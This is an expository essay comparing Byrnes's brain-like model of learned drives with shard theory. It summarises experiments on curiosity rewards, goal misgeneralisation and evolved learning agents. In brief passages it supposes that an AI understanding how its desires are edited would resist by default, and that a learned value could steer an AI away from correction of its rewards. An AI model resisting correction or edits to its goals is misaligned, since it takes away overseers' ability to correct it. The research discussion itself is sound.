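Byrnes proposes a detailed version of this explanation, in which the brain contains many predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one hard-wired signal, using any pattern of activity in the learning subsystem that helps.

Suppose a young child has an innate sugar detector on the tongue. The steering subsystem produces a signal of 1 when the detector finds sugar and 0 when it doesn't. The child's cortex has learned many features, including one that represents cake and one that represents plates. A predictor estimates the signal by adding up the weights of the active features. It then subtracts its prediction from the actual signal and adds half of this error to the weight of every active feature, much as a Q-learner corrects its table. Byrnes doesn't specify this rule.

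Both weights start at 0. The child eats a slice of cake from a plate, so both features are active when the sugar arrives. The error is 1, and each weight rises to 0.5. An empty plate then produces a prediction of 0.5, but no sugar arrives, so the plate's weight falls to 0.25. The next slice produces a prediction of 0.75, and the remaining error of 0.25 raises the cake's weight to 0.625 and the plate's to 0.375. After ten slices and ten empty plates, the weights are about 0.96 for cake and 0.02 for plates.

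The predictor now responds to cake, although neither the child's genes nor any person specified which neurons would represent it. A fixed circuit can't be wired in advance to the place where the concept will form, so Byrnes proposes a predictor that draws on many neurons and learns which ones are useful.

The prediction can also guide plans. Imagining cake activates some of the same features as seeing it, so the thought of walking to a bakery raises the predicted sugar to 0.96 before the child eats anything. The steering subsystem has no representation of a bakery, but it can respond to the number. It also receives hunger signals from the body, and Byrnes suggests in his earlier post that it uses them to determine whether a prediction of food counts for or against a plan.

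Suppose the steering subsystem multiplies the prediction by 1 when the child is hungry and by −0.5 when the child is overfull, and the walk lowers the plan's value by 0.3. The plan is then worth 0.96 − 0.3 = 0.66 to the hungry child and −0.48 − 0.3 = −0.78 to the overfull child. The child's concept of cake and the predictor's weights are the same in both cases, but the child wants cake only when hungry. Byrnes cites experiments with salt-deprived rats as evidence that animals can adjust in this way without further trial and error.

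Predicting sugar a fraction of a second ahead would do little to motivate a half-hour walk. Byrnes therefore suggests that when the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own, it treats the current prediction as the real signal. The predictor can then learn to anticipate its own later predictions. The slice predicts sugar, the bakery window predicts the slice, and the thought of going out predicts the window. Once the child takes a bite, the steering subsystem overrides the prediction with what the tongue detects. A value function spreads value back from a reward in much the same way.

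The same arrangement could connect simple reactions to abstract thoughts. Byrnes imagines a predictor for crying that has learned to respond to the idea of kittens shivering in the rain. An article in Asterisk magazine applies the theory to the shame the writer would feel after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The hypothalamus could not represent a scientist or professional respect, but predictors trained on simpler social reactions might respond to the writer's thoughts about both.

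The article also describes Byrnes's account of laughter, in which an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. A predictor learns which situations set off the circuit, and as a child's concepts develop, those situations come to include jokes and awkward conversations. Researchers have found circuits for the original reaction in tickled rats, but the extension to jokes is Byrnes's hypothesis.

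The best evidence that learned content can shape a reward signal comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether a note has come out closer to the memorised version or further from it, and this corrective signal weakens when the bird sings to a mate. No fixed detector for sound could do this, because the standard depends on which older bird the young one heard. Fruit flies provide weaker support. They have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning region, which would fit a region that trains many separate predictors. Neither case shows that human brains contain the predictors Byrnes describes, and his proposals about particular circuits and social instincts remain incomplete, according to the article.

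### How long the drive keeps correcting

Byrnes's theory explains why concepts learned early have an advantage, an idea that is also central to shard theory. Suppose the child grows up, studies neuroscience and learns that eating cake produces a certain signal in the brain. A new feature representing that signal is now active whenever she eats cake. The cake feature already predicts 0.96 of the sugar, so the remaining error is only 0.04. The new feature gains half of that, or 0.02, which leaves almost nothing to learn. She still wants cake and hardly wants the brain signal, although both predict the sugar equally well. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".

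The two accounts differ in how much control the drive keeps after learning. In Byrnes's picture, the steering subsystem keeps comparing predictions with what happens. If the bakery starts making cake with no sugar or sweetener, the learned weight on cake halves with each slice eaten, from 0.96 to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.12 (ignoring the plate). The learned desire lasts only as long as the drive keeps confirming it or the person avoids testing it.

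Shard theory puts more weight on the possibility of avoiding correction. Turner argues, for instance, that people who care about their dogs avoid experiences that would make them care only about pleasure, because they can foresee what would happen to their dogs. A shard formed by past rewards can therefore influence which rewards the person receives in future. He applies the same reasoning to an AI that leaves its reward button alone.

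Byrnes accepts much of this. He wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects an AI that understood how its desires were being edited to resist by default. But in his model a desire can't easily escape the steering subsystem's influence, because that subsystem evaluates thoughts as well as experiences. If imagining a plan produces a bad enough prediction, the brain drops the plan before the person acts on it. He therefore warns against treating the two subsystems as rival agents and compares them to gears in one machine.

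The evidence doesn't establish how often learned desires go uncorrected in people. Drug addiction shows that a strong reward can overturn long-held priorities. People who refuse to try a drug show that priorities can also keep a person from experiencing the reward. Both theories allow for both cases. Their predictions would differ for a person who could neither avoid an experience nor act on it, but such a test would be hard to arrange for a desire that matters.

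### How complicated the drives must be

Turner infers from the location problem that the innate machinery is relatively simple. Most adult values would then come from a general learning process, some basic rewards and the person's surroundings. Byrnes's account requires a more elaborate set of drives, with perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, each with a corresponding signal. He thinks people have innate circuits behind sympathy, guilt, status and a sense of fairness, though he doesn't expect these circuits to match the everyday meanings of the words.

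The gap between the two views narrows when someone estimates the amounts involved. According to a comment on *The heritability of human values*, describing the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while fully describing what one adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Thousands of lines would be a lot for a single drive, but very little compared with the full description. In a discussion of shard theory, one proponent also accepted a summary in which evolution had added a number of nudges towards things such as friendship, many of them shared with other mammals.

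Byrnes's best argument for specific drives concerns high-functioning sociopaths who, he says, can explain what would be honourable or just but aren't motivated to do it. If acquiring the right concepts were enough, these people would care about justice. His examples come partly from personal acquaintance, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled study. Still, they fit a distinction the litter robots also illustrate: concepts determine which desires a reward can produce, but a concept may produce no desire without a suitable reward.

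In another exchange, a reader challenged Byrnes's claim that people imitate others because they want to. The reader argued that children seem to absorb much of their culture without any reward for it, and might absorb kindness the same way. Byrnes replied that people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest, so being kind is a choice that needs a motive. He traces the desire to copy people one admires to an innate social drive. The reader largely conceded but suggested that culture might still affect how the drive develops.

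Inherited differences don't prove that drives are complicated. Political attitudes are partly heritable, though no one thinks genes contain a circuit for voting a particular way. Mathematical ability is heritable too, and Turner suggests that genes could affect it through general settings, such as how neurons first connect. Some apparent drives might instead be biases in attention. A commenter on Turner's essay cites research suggesting that people notice shapes like snakes and spiders more readily than others, which gives them more chances to learn to fear them. An observer might then mistake the effect of a prewired sense for an innate fear.

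### Getting an agent to care about trees

A designer who wants an agent to care about living trees has no sensor for "living tree". A camera with a simple pattern detector can register something tall, green and brown, but it will also respond to plastic trees. Whether the agent ends up valuing living trees or the pattern depends on its concepts and on the order in which it sees examples.

Suppose the agent has one feature for looking like a tree and another for being alive, and that it learns by the same rule as the sugar predictor. It first meets only living trees. On the first example, each feature gets a weight of 0.5. This makes the prediction correct, so learning stops. If the designer turns learning off at this point, the agent rates a living tree at 1 and a plastic one at 0.5. It now cares partly about whether a tree is alive, which its detector can't detect.

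If the designer leaves learning on and plastic trees appear, the detector responds to them too. After ten plastic and ten living trees, the weight for looking like a tree is about 0.97 and the weight for being alive is about 0.03. Correction from the drive has made the agent's desire match the detector, removing the preference for living trees that the designer wanted. Continued correction helps when the detector is more accurate than the agent's early concepts, as with cake and plates, but does harm when the agent's concepts are closer to the designer's intention than the detector is.

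The designer could instead inspect each tree and cancel the signal when the tree is plastic. After ten living and ten plastic trees, presented alternately, the feature for being alive would have a weight of 0.96. But Byrnes expects accurate signals from people to be rare and expensive, while an agent may need many reward signals a second. As a compromise, he suggests that people provide occasional corrections and learned predictors fill in the rest. Even perfect corrections would fail if the agent couldn't tell living trees from plastic ones, as with the two kinds of fungus. A designer may therefore want an agent to learn a good deal about the world before giving it a drive, although drives are usually pictured as the starting point. Similarly, Turner would keep the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing the button would do.

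Turner's argument applies before training, when the concept doesn't yet exist. After training, a designer, unlike evolution, can look for the concept in the network. Byrnes suggests that with good enough tools for reading networks, a designer could find a concept and set its desirability by hand. This would bypass the crude detector, but it would depend on how well the designer had identified the concept, and later learning could change what the concept covers.

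In January 2026, Byrnes revised his list of drives that designers might put into an AI with a brain-like structure. The list includes raising a company's bank balance and inventing a better solar cell. A bank balance is easy to measure, but Byrnes notes that nobody knows how to implement a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants. He has also considered having people replace the steering subsystem and judge the AI's thoughts directly. He objects that people would be too slow, and that reading the AI's thoughts would be like judging the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's play from a list of the connections in his brain.

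A reader pointed out that Carlsen's own steering subsystem doesn't understand chess either. The reader argued that people wouldn't have to read the AI's thoughts if they could train predictors for outcomes they do understand, such as the Earth's future climate, and judge plans by those predictions. The reader admitted that a complete list of such outcomes might be impossible to write. Byrnes agreed and added the idea to his text, last revised in March 2026.

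In the same text, Byrnes thinks a highly capable AI will have to keep learning while it works, as people do. This is a problem for a designer who hopes to stop the learning once the agent has the right desires. The tree-loving agent would keep encountering plastic trees with its detector switched on, and someone would have to keep cancelling the signal.

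## Evidence from what trained agents attend to

The litter robots and the tree-loving agent were calculations on paper, with two features each. An agent trained on images could follow many more cues, and researchers have tested which ones it learns to follow. Some experiments keep the drive the same and change the features, while others keep the reward the same and let several cues predict it equally well.

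### One drive, four sets of features

A curiosity drive, in its simplest form, gives an agent reward for failing to predict what happens next. The agent has a predictor that takes the current observation *x* and the chosen act *a* and guesses the features of the next observation, *x*′. The reward is the size of the mistake:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here φ turns an observation into a list of features, and f is the predictor's guess at that list. The agent squares the error in each feature and adds up the results. The predictor keeps learning, so familiar places bring less and less reward, and the agent gets more by going somewhere new. The formula doesn't specify which features to use, so a designer can replace φ and keep the drive.

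In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this drive in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. In the main experiments, the agents learned without the game's score or any signal that a game had ended. The researchers compared four kinds of feature. The simplest was the raw pixels of the screen. Random features came from a neural network whose random starting weights never changed. A third kind came from a network that learned to compress each image and then rebuild it. Inverse-dynamics features came from a network that learned to work out which action the agent had taken between two successive images, so they should mostly track things the agent can affect.

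Raw pixels worked badly in all nine games used to compare the four representations, probably because small, irrelevant details on the screen dominated the prediction error. The curious agent scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. The figures in an appendix are slightly lower, at 71% and 67%, for most of training. The inverse-dynamics features, which are learned, beat the random ones in only 55% of the games.

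Learned features had a clearer advantage when the agent moved to a new level of Super Mario Bros. Practice on the first level helped both kinds of agent on a similar-looking second level. On a level with a night-time colour scheme, it helped only the agent with learned features.

Game scores are an indirect measure of what a curious agent seeks. The agents often avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points. Burda and colleagues suspect that curious agents do well in many games because designers made progress bring new sights. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than one acting at random.

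The experiment shows that a curiosity drive can succeed or fail depending on its features. It can't show that representation matters more than the drive, because the features were part of the drive. In every version, the network that chose actions took the screen images as input, so changing the features φ changed what earned reward but not what the agent could see. In Byrnes's terms, the designers altered the sensory processing inside the steering subsystem.

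### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error has the well-known flaw that it can draw an agent to random events from which it has nothing left to learn. Suppose a robot can explore a corridor or watch a screen that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. Its squared prediction error in the corridor is 1 on the first visit and halves each time, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its best guess for the screen is always 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever colour appears, so the squared error stays at 0.25. From the fourth visit onwards, the screen brings more reward than the corridor.

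Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still managed to reach the reward after much longer training.

A designer could try to fix this by choosing features φ that leave out the screen, so that the screen brings no reward. Inverse-dynamics features should leave it out when the picture changes by itself, because the picture then carries no information about what the agent did. But when the agent controls the channel, a new picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so a network trained to identify the agent's actions will tend to keep the picture in its features.

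In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured how much this kind of noise matters in a version of Mountain Car. They added a control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. They counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited, averaging over five runs.

| What the agent gets reward for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
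|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Improvement in its predictor | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The last row shows their own method, which changes the drive by rewarding the fall in prediction error from one round of learning to the next. In the example, the corridor would bring rewards of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, while the screen would bring 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The full method compares logarithms of the errors and trains a second network to estimate what the predictor's error used to be. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the basic idea of rewarding an agent for improving its model of the world in the early 1990s.

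Noise did the least damage to this method, but without noise it explored less than the other two in the table. Its lead over disagreement among predictors, 67% to 61%, is smaller than the variation between its own runs. In a three-room maze with a wall of random pixels, it visited the most places, about 1,430 of 2,176, but another method did best in the same maze without noise. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for a ranking of methods.

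Better features can't fix every curiosity drive. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off for good. If the agent plays with the display instead, the display stays on but reveals nothing about the alarm. It shows random colours whose odds the agent already knows.

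Suppose the agent thinks the alarm has an even chance of ever ringing and gets reward for surprise, measured in bits, with a fair coin toss worth one bit. Whether it plays or inspects, it first sees one of four equally likely signals, worth two bits. If it plays, the display then adds one bit at every second step, while a dark display adds nothing. The alarm is also, on average, at least as surprising to an agent that skipped the inspection as to one that didn't. The agent therefore gets more reward by playing, and Viteri and colleagues prove that this holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Yet an agent that inspected would miss nothing by forgoing the display, because it could generate random colours itself.

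This agent makes the best possible forecasts from what it has seen, so its mistake comes from its drive. Rewards for rare observations, or for control over future observations, can lead to the same choice. Rewarding the total information gained, without discounting, avoids the problem when the number of possible worlds is finite. The proof concerns agents that maximise their reward exactly, so it can't show how often an agent that is still learning would make this mistake.

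Byrnes points out that curiosity alone doesn't specify what an agent should be curious about. Human speech and ripples in sand both contain patterns that are hard to learn, and a robot rewarded only for real improvement in its predictions might spend years studying the sand. A built-in bias such as newborns' attention to faces could direct its curiosity towards people.

Byrnes thinks that an AI needs a curiosity drive early in training, but that its designer could probably turn the drive off later. By then, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned from experience that seeking new information helps. It would behave as if it were curious, but its goal would determine what it wanted to find out.

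### Several cues for the same reward

When several cues predict a reward equally well, the reward can also leave open which of them an agent should follow. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than what its designer meant the reward to teach. This differs from a failure in which the agent stops working.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still collected the coin more often than it would have by accident, so the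 coin had some influence.

The result was similar in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. It trained where keys were scarce, and when the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, even those it didn't need.

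The CoinRun agents also show that two parts of an agent can learn different goals even when they share a reward and features. Each agent had a policy that chose its actions and another part that estimated values, and both used the same network to process images. The value estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy instead favoured moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there.

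A designer can give the reward more influence by training the agent on levels where the cues don't always appear together. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. The maze was harder to fix because, as Langosco and colleagues found, agents relied on the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

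It is surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent would lose little reward by ignoring the coin. An agent that always ran to the end, and never hit a misplaced coin by accident, would earn 10 in 98% of levels and nothing in the rest, for an average of 9.8, only 0.2 below the maximum. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal if levels that separate the cues are rare enough.

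The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest expected shortfall instead. The agent that runs to the end falls short by 10 whenever the coin is elsewhere, however rare those levels are, so this objective would rule it out. The possible training levels must still include some with a misplaced coin. If the coin and the wall always appear together, an agent that follows the coin and an agent that follows the wall score the same under either objective.

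### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to follow colour instead of shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test. The program shrank each image before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. When the red line disappeared, the agent couldn't see it to choose it. They redrew the objects, used smaller mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

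The explanation seems to lie in how the images encode colour. Each image has separate layers for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and green layers. Against a black background, an agent can detect the objects in these layers:

| Object | Red layer | Green layer |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
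| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can earn the full reward by looking for the yellow line in either the red or the green layer. If it uses the green layer, it can't see a red line, so it goes for the gem. It can see both the gem and a green line, and it chooses the line because only the line has the shape it trained on. An agent that uses the red layer should choose a red line over the gem, and the gem over a green line.

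To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents against a black background, changing only the random seed, which set each network's initial weights and its training mazes. When given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference. The agents' choices between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

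The designers' colour encoding made these preferences possible. All the agents received the same reward, and chance determined which preference each one acquired. But the colour layers can't fully explain the preferences, because agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one layer, also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers don't know why.

Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and also moved through the maze competently. A designer who trained and tested only a few agents would probably never see that preference, but the next training run could produce it.

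### Goals left over from earlier training

Designers often train an agent on one task and then another, so the first reward can affect what the agent learns from the second. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents, each to find one of 12 coloured shapes, then trained copies of them on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

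The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen together. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and for about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent trained on crosses and then on diamonds still tended to favour crosses over shapes it had never trained on.

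In these mazes, shape influenced choices more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of image-processing network they used, but the earlier agents that favoured colour used a network of the same general type. Image size may also matter. Brown and Young's agents received images 128 pixels wide, compared with 64 in the earlier experiments, so they probably saw each shape more clearly.

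They describe the learning with a small model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In each stage, training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Features that the network learns faster take a larger share of the increase.

Suppose the target is 5, all values start at 0 and the network learns shape four times as fast as colour. Training on red crosses gives the cross shape a value of 4 and red a value of 1. The designer then switches to red diamonds. These already have a value of 1 because they are red, so training adds the remaining 4 by raising the diamond shape's value by 3.2 and red's by 0.8.

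| | Cross | Diamond | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After further training on red diamonds | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

If the agent meets a cross and a diamond in a new colour, the cross leads by 0.8. In the model, the agent then goes for the cross about 69% of the time if it goes for either, although its latest reward was for diamonds. The diamond shape would have reached 4 if the second goal had been a diamond in a new colour, but red already predicted some of the reward, so the agent had less to learn about diamonds. Byrnes's example of the neuroscientist who already wants cake works in the same way.

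The full model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages, although the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and the random seed had mattered a lot in the earlier mazes, so their averages over many sequences are more reliable than the result for any single sequence.

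### When the goal shapes the representation

Features affect what an agent learns to pursue, but the agent's goal also affects which differences are worth representing. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) builds a theory on this idea. In the theory, the goal determines the states, whereas in standard reinforcement learning a designer first defines the states and then attaches rewards to them.

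They define an experience as a sequence of acts and observations. Each way of acting gives a probability distribution over experiences, which states how likely each one is. A goal ranks these distributions, and those it ranks as equal form one telic state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose.

Their main example is a walk to a park by one of four routes. If the walker only cares about reaching the park, all four routes belong to one telic state and the walker can ignore the differences between them. If the walker also wants coffee, and only two of the routes pass the café, the same four routes fall into two telic states, one with coffee and one without, and the walker has to tell them apart.

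The definition uses probabilities because a plan may not determine the outcome. A walker who wants to maximize the chance of coffee could toss a coin to choose between a route with a café and one without. This plan gives a 50% chance of coffee, so it belongs to a third telic state, ranked between certain coffee and no coffee. Drives can also change how experiences are grouped. A hungry rat in a maze can treat all routes that are equally likely to lead to food as one, but when it becomes thirsty it needs to group them by whether they lead to water.

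The theory offers a way to understand CoinRun. In the training levels, every run that reached the coin also reached the end of the level, so the goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" grouped the runs identically. The agent's network learned its features while learning to earn the reward, so nothing in training pushed it to represent the coin separately from the end of the level. Moving the coin in some levels makes the goals group the runs differently, and the distinction then affects reward.

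Sensors still limit what an agent can tell apart, as they did with the two kinds of fungus. In this theory, two routes that produce the same observations for the same acts are the same experience, so the agent can't put them in different groups, whatever its goal.

Brain studies provide some evidence that goals affect representation. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour of dots on a screen or the main direction in which they moved. The same dots produced different activity in the prefrontal cortex depending on the task. The paper also describes an experiment in which people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Activity in several brain areas reflected how useful each object was for the current purpose.

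Goals can also distort what people report seeing. In a third experiment, participants looked at blends of a face and a scene and earned money for correctly saying which was stronger. They also got a bonus when a particular one, such as the face, was actually stronger, regardless of their answer. Both their answers and their brain activity shifted towards the category that would bring the bonus, although biased answers could only cost them money.

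These experiments used training, instructions or payment to give temporary goals to people and animals whose senses and concepts had already developed. The results show that a current goal can change how a brain represents what is in front of it, but they can't show how far an inborn drive, such as hunger, determines which concepts an animal forms.

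## Evidence from agents that inherit both goals and behaviour

The maze agents started with random networks, and their designers supplied the rewards. An animal inherits both its drives and some ready-made behaviour, and simulated evolution can imitate this. Each agent's genes are a list of numbers. Some determine what the agent counts as good, and others how it first behaves. Agents that do well leave more offspring, which carry slightly altered copies of their genes. Experimenters can switch off learning or part of the inheritance to estimate how much each contributes.

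### A world of plants and carnivores

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls they could bump into.

Each agent inherited the starting weights of two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move, and learning changed its weights. The evaluation network turned the same input into a single number, an estimate of how good the situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The evaluation network therefore served as the agent's drives, and the starting weights of the action network gave it a starting policy.

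The original paper left out the learning rates and many other settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) chose their own when they rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. An agent sees up to four squares in each of four directions. The signal from a plant rises from 0.5 at four squares away to 1 when the plant is adjacent. The agent also senses its own energy and health, and it dies when either runs out. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy, and a plant restores up to 100, the most an agent can hold. A carnivore's bite removes a tenth of full health.

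After each move, the agent compares its new evaluation E with the previous one:

r = E(now) − E(before)

If r is positive, the agent becomes more likely to make the same move in that situation, and if r is negative, less likely. Suppose a plant is four squares to the north and the agent steps north, so that the plant's signal rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the agent's genes give this signal a weight of 3, its evaluation rises from 1.5 to 2, and it learns to approach plants. An agent with the same senses and starting policy but a weight of −3 learns to avoid plants, because its evaluation falls from −1.5 to −2.

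The formula for r is potential-based shaping with γ equal to 1. If a learner added up all its future rewards, they would mostly cancel. This agent learns only from the change that follows its latest move, so its inherited evaluations can have a lasting effect on its habits.

### How long the populations survived

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than those with only one. They published no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind in the rebuilt world. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

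| Population | Average survival (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Neither, moving at random | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The population survived about 239 steps longer when learning was added to evolution, but only about 61 steps longer when evolution was added to learning. Learning alone had also outlasted evolution alone in the original experiment. But selection probably has little time to work in 2,000 steps, so the figures are better evidence of how populations cope at first than of what evolution can achieve.

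It is odd that learning alone succeeded, because without inheritance nothing had tuned the evaluations that guided it. Learning may have helped simply by making agents change their behaviour when their evaluation fell, so fewer of them kept walking into the same wall. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo didn't test this explanation.

They also tested another form of policy, replacing the action network with a list of two soft if-then rules. Populations with these rules survived for an average of 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone. Both averages were higher than the neural networks' average with learning and evolution. They conclude that the way an agent represents its policy can matter more than adding evolution. However, they also replaced the evaluation network with a list of rules, so the gain may have come partly from representing the drives differently.

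None of these populations inherited drives without also inheriting starting behaviour. The table therefore can't separate the contributions of the two.

### How learned behaviour becomes innate

Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond their original time limit, for more than three million steps. As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo recount, agents at first had to learn to approach plants during their lives. Over many generations, this tendency became part of the inherited action network. The genes for evaluating plants therefore mattered most early on, when agents needed them to learn the habit, and the genes for behaviour mattered more later.

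Through the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, a learned habit can become inborn over generations, even though agents don't pass on what they have learned. Learning takes time, and an agent makes harmful mistakes while it learns. An agent born closer to the right habit makes fewer of them and tends to leave more offspring.

Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation shows why learning can speed up evolution. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes the simulated creatures as having 20 genes for 20 possible connections, and benefiting only if every connection is right. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million. Without learning, a creature with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour creatures that are closer to the right combination.

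Hinton and Nowlan let some genes leave a connection open, and the creature tried random settings for it during its life. If *k* connections are open and the rest are correct, the creature needs 2ᵏ tries on average, which is 1,024 with ten open connections and 32 with five. Each additional correct gene therefore helps, because the creature finds the answer sooner. The philosopher David Papineau describes the same obstacle for complex innate behaviour, whose parts may depend on separate genes and be useless until all of them are in place. If an animal can learn the missing parts, it benefits from the ones it already has innately.

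The long run also produced an effect called shielding. Once agents are born with good behaviour, a faulty evaluation network does them little harm, so selection no longer corrects it. The learning rule in the rebuilt world may explain this. It changes the weights in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability the policy gave to the move the agent made. An update for a move with a probability of 0.999 therefore has 1/500 of the effect it would have at 0.5. An agent born almost certain to approach plants could keep eating them all its life, even if its evaluation network rated them as bad.

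Within a single agent, drives and starting behaviour are separate, because drives are in the evaluation network and starting behaviour is in the action network. Over generations, a useful behaviour that agents once learned through the evaluation network can become inborn in the action network. An early agent that has learned to approach plants may therefore behave like a late one that was born doing so. An experimenter could tell them apart by replacing both action networks with random ones and letting the agents learn again. The early agent would learn to approach plants again, but the late one might learn to avoid them if its evaluation network had decayed.

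### When a drive is worth inheriting

Batali and Grundy, who argued that every learner needs at least one innate evaluation, also tested when such evaluations evolve. They thought direct readings of health and energy had made the task easy for Ackley and Littman's agents. Their own agents lived in abstract worlds with 16 numbered states and four possible actions. Each state changed an agent's fitness by −1, 0 or 1. The agent received only the state's number, as four binary digits, with no direct reading of fitness.

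In the first world, count-flip, each act flips one of the digits, and the best states have exactly two 1s. In mod-inc, each act adds between 0 and 3 to the state's number, and fitness depends on the remainder after division by 3. In small-world, fitness and the effects of acts each follow a short, simple cycle, but the cycles are out of step, which makes the best act harder to work out.

Batali and Grundy compared three ways of choosing an act. One kind of agent went straight from state to act, as a policy does. Another predicted a score for each act and chose the act with the highest score, much like an agent with a value function. The third predicted the next state and then used an inherited network to evaluate it. Each kind had a learning and a non-learning version, making six architectures. The learning versions also inherited a reinforcement network that stayed fixed for life and served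 as the drive by evaluating states.

Each combination ran ten times with 60 agents per generation. Learners met every state either 100 or 500 times in their lives. The table gives average fitness after 200 generations, first for agents that did not learn, then for learners that met each state 500 times.

| How the agent chose | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the state | 0.69 → 0.63 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.63 |
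| By predicted score | 0.77 → 0.62 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| By predicted next state | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.29 | 0.38 → 0.55 |

Learning reliably helped only in small-world, and even there it made no significant difference to agents that predicted scores. This is partly because fitness was an average over the whole life, so learners' early mistakes lowered their fitness.

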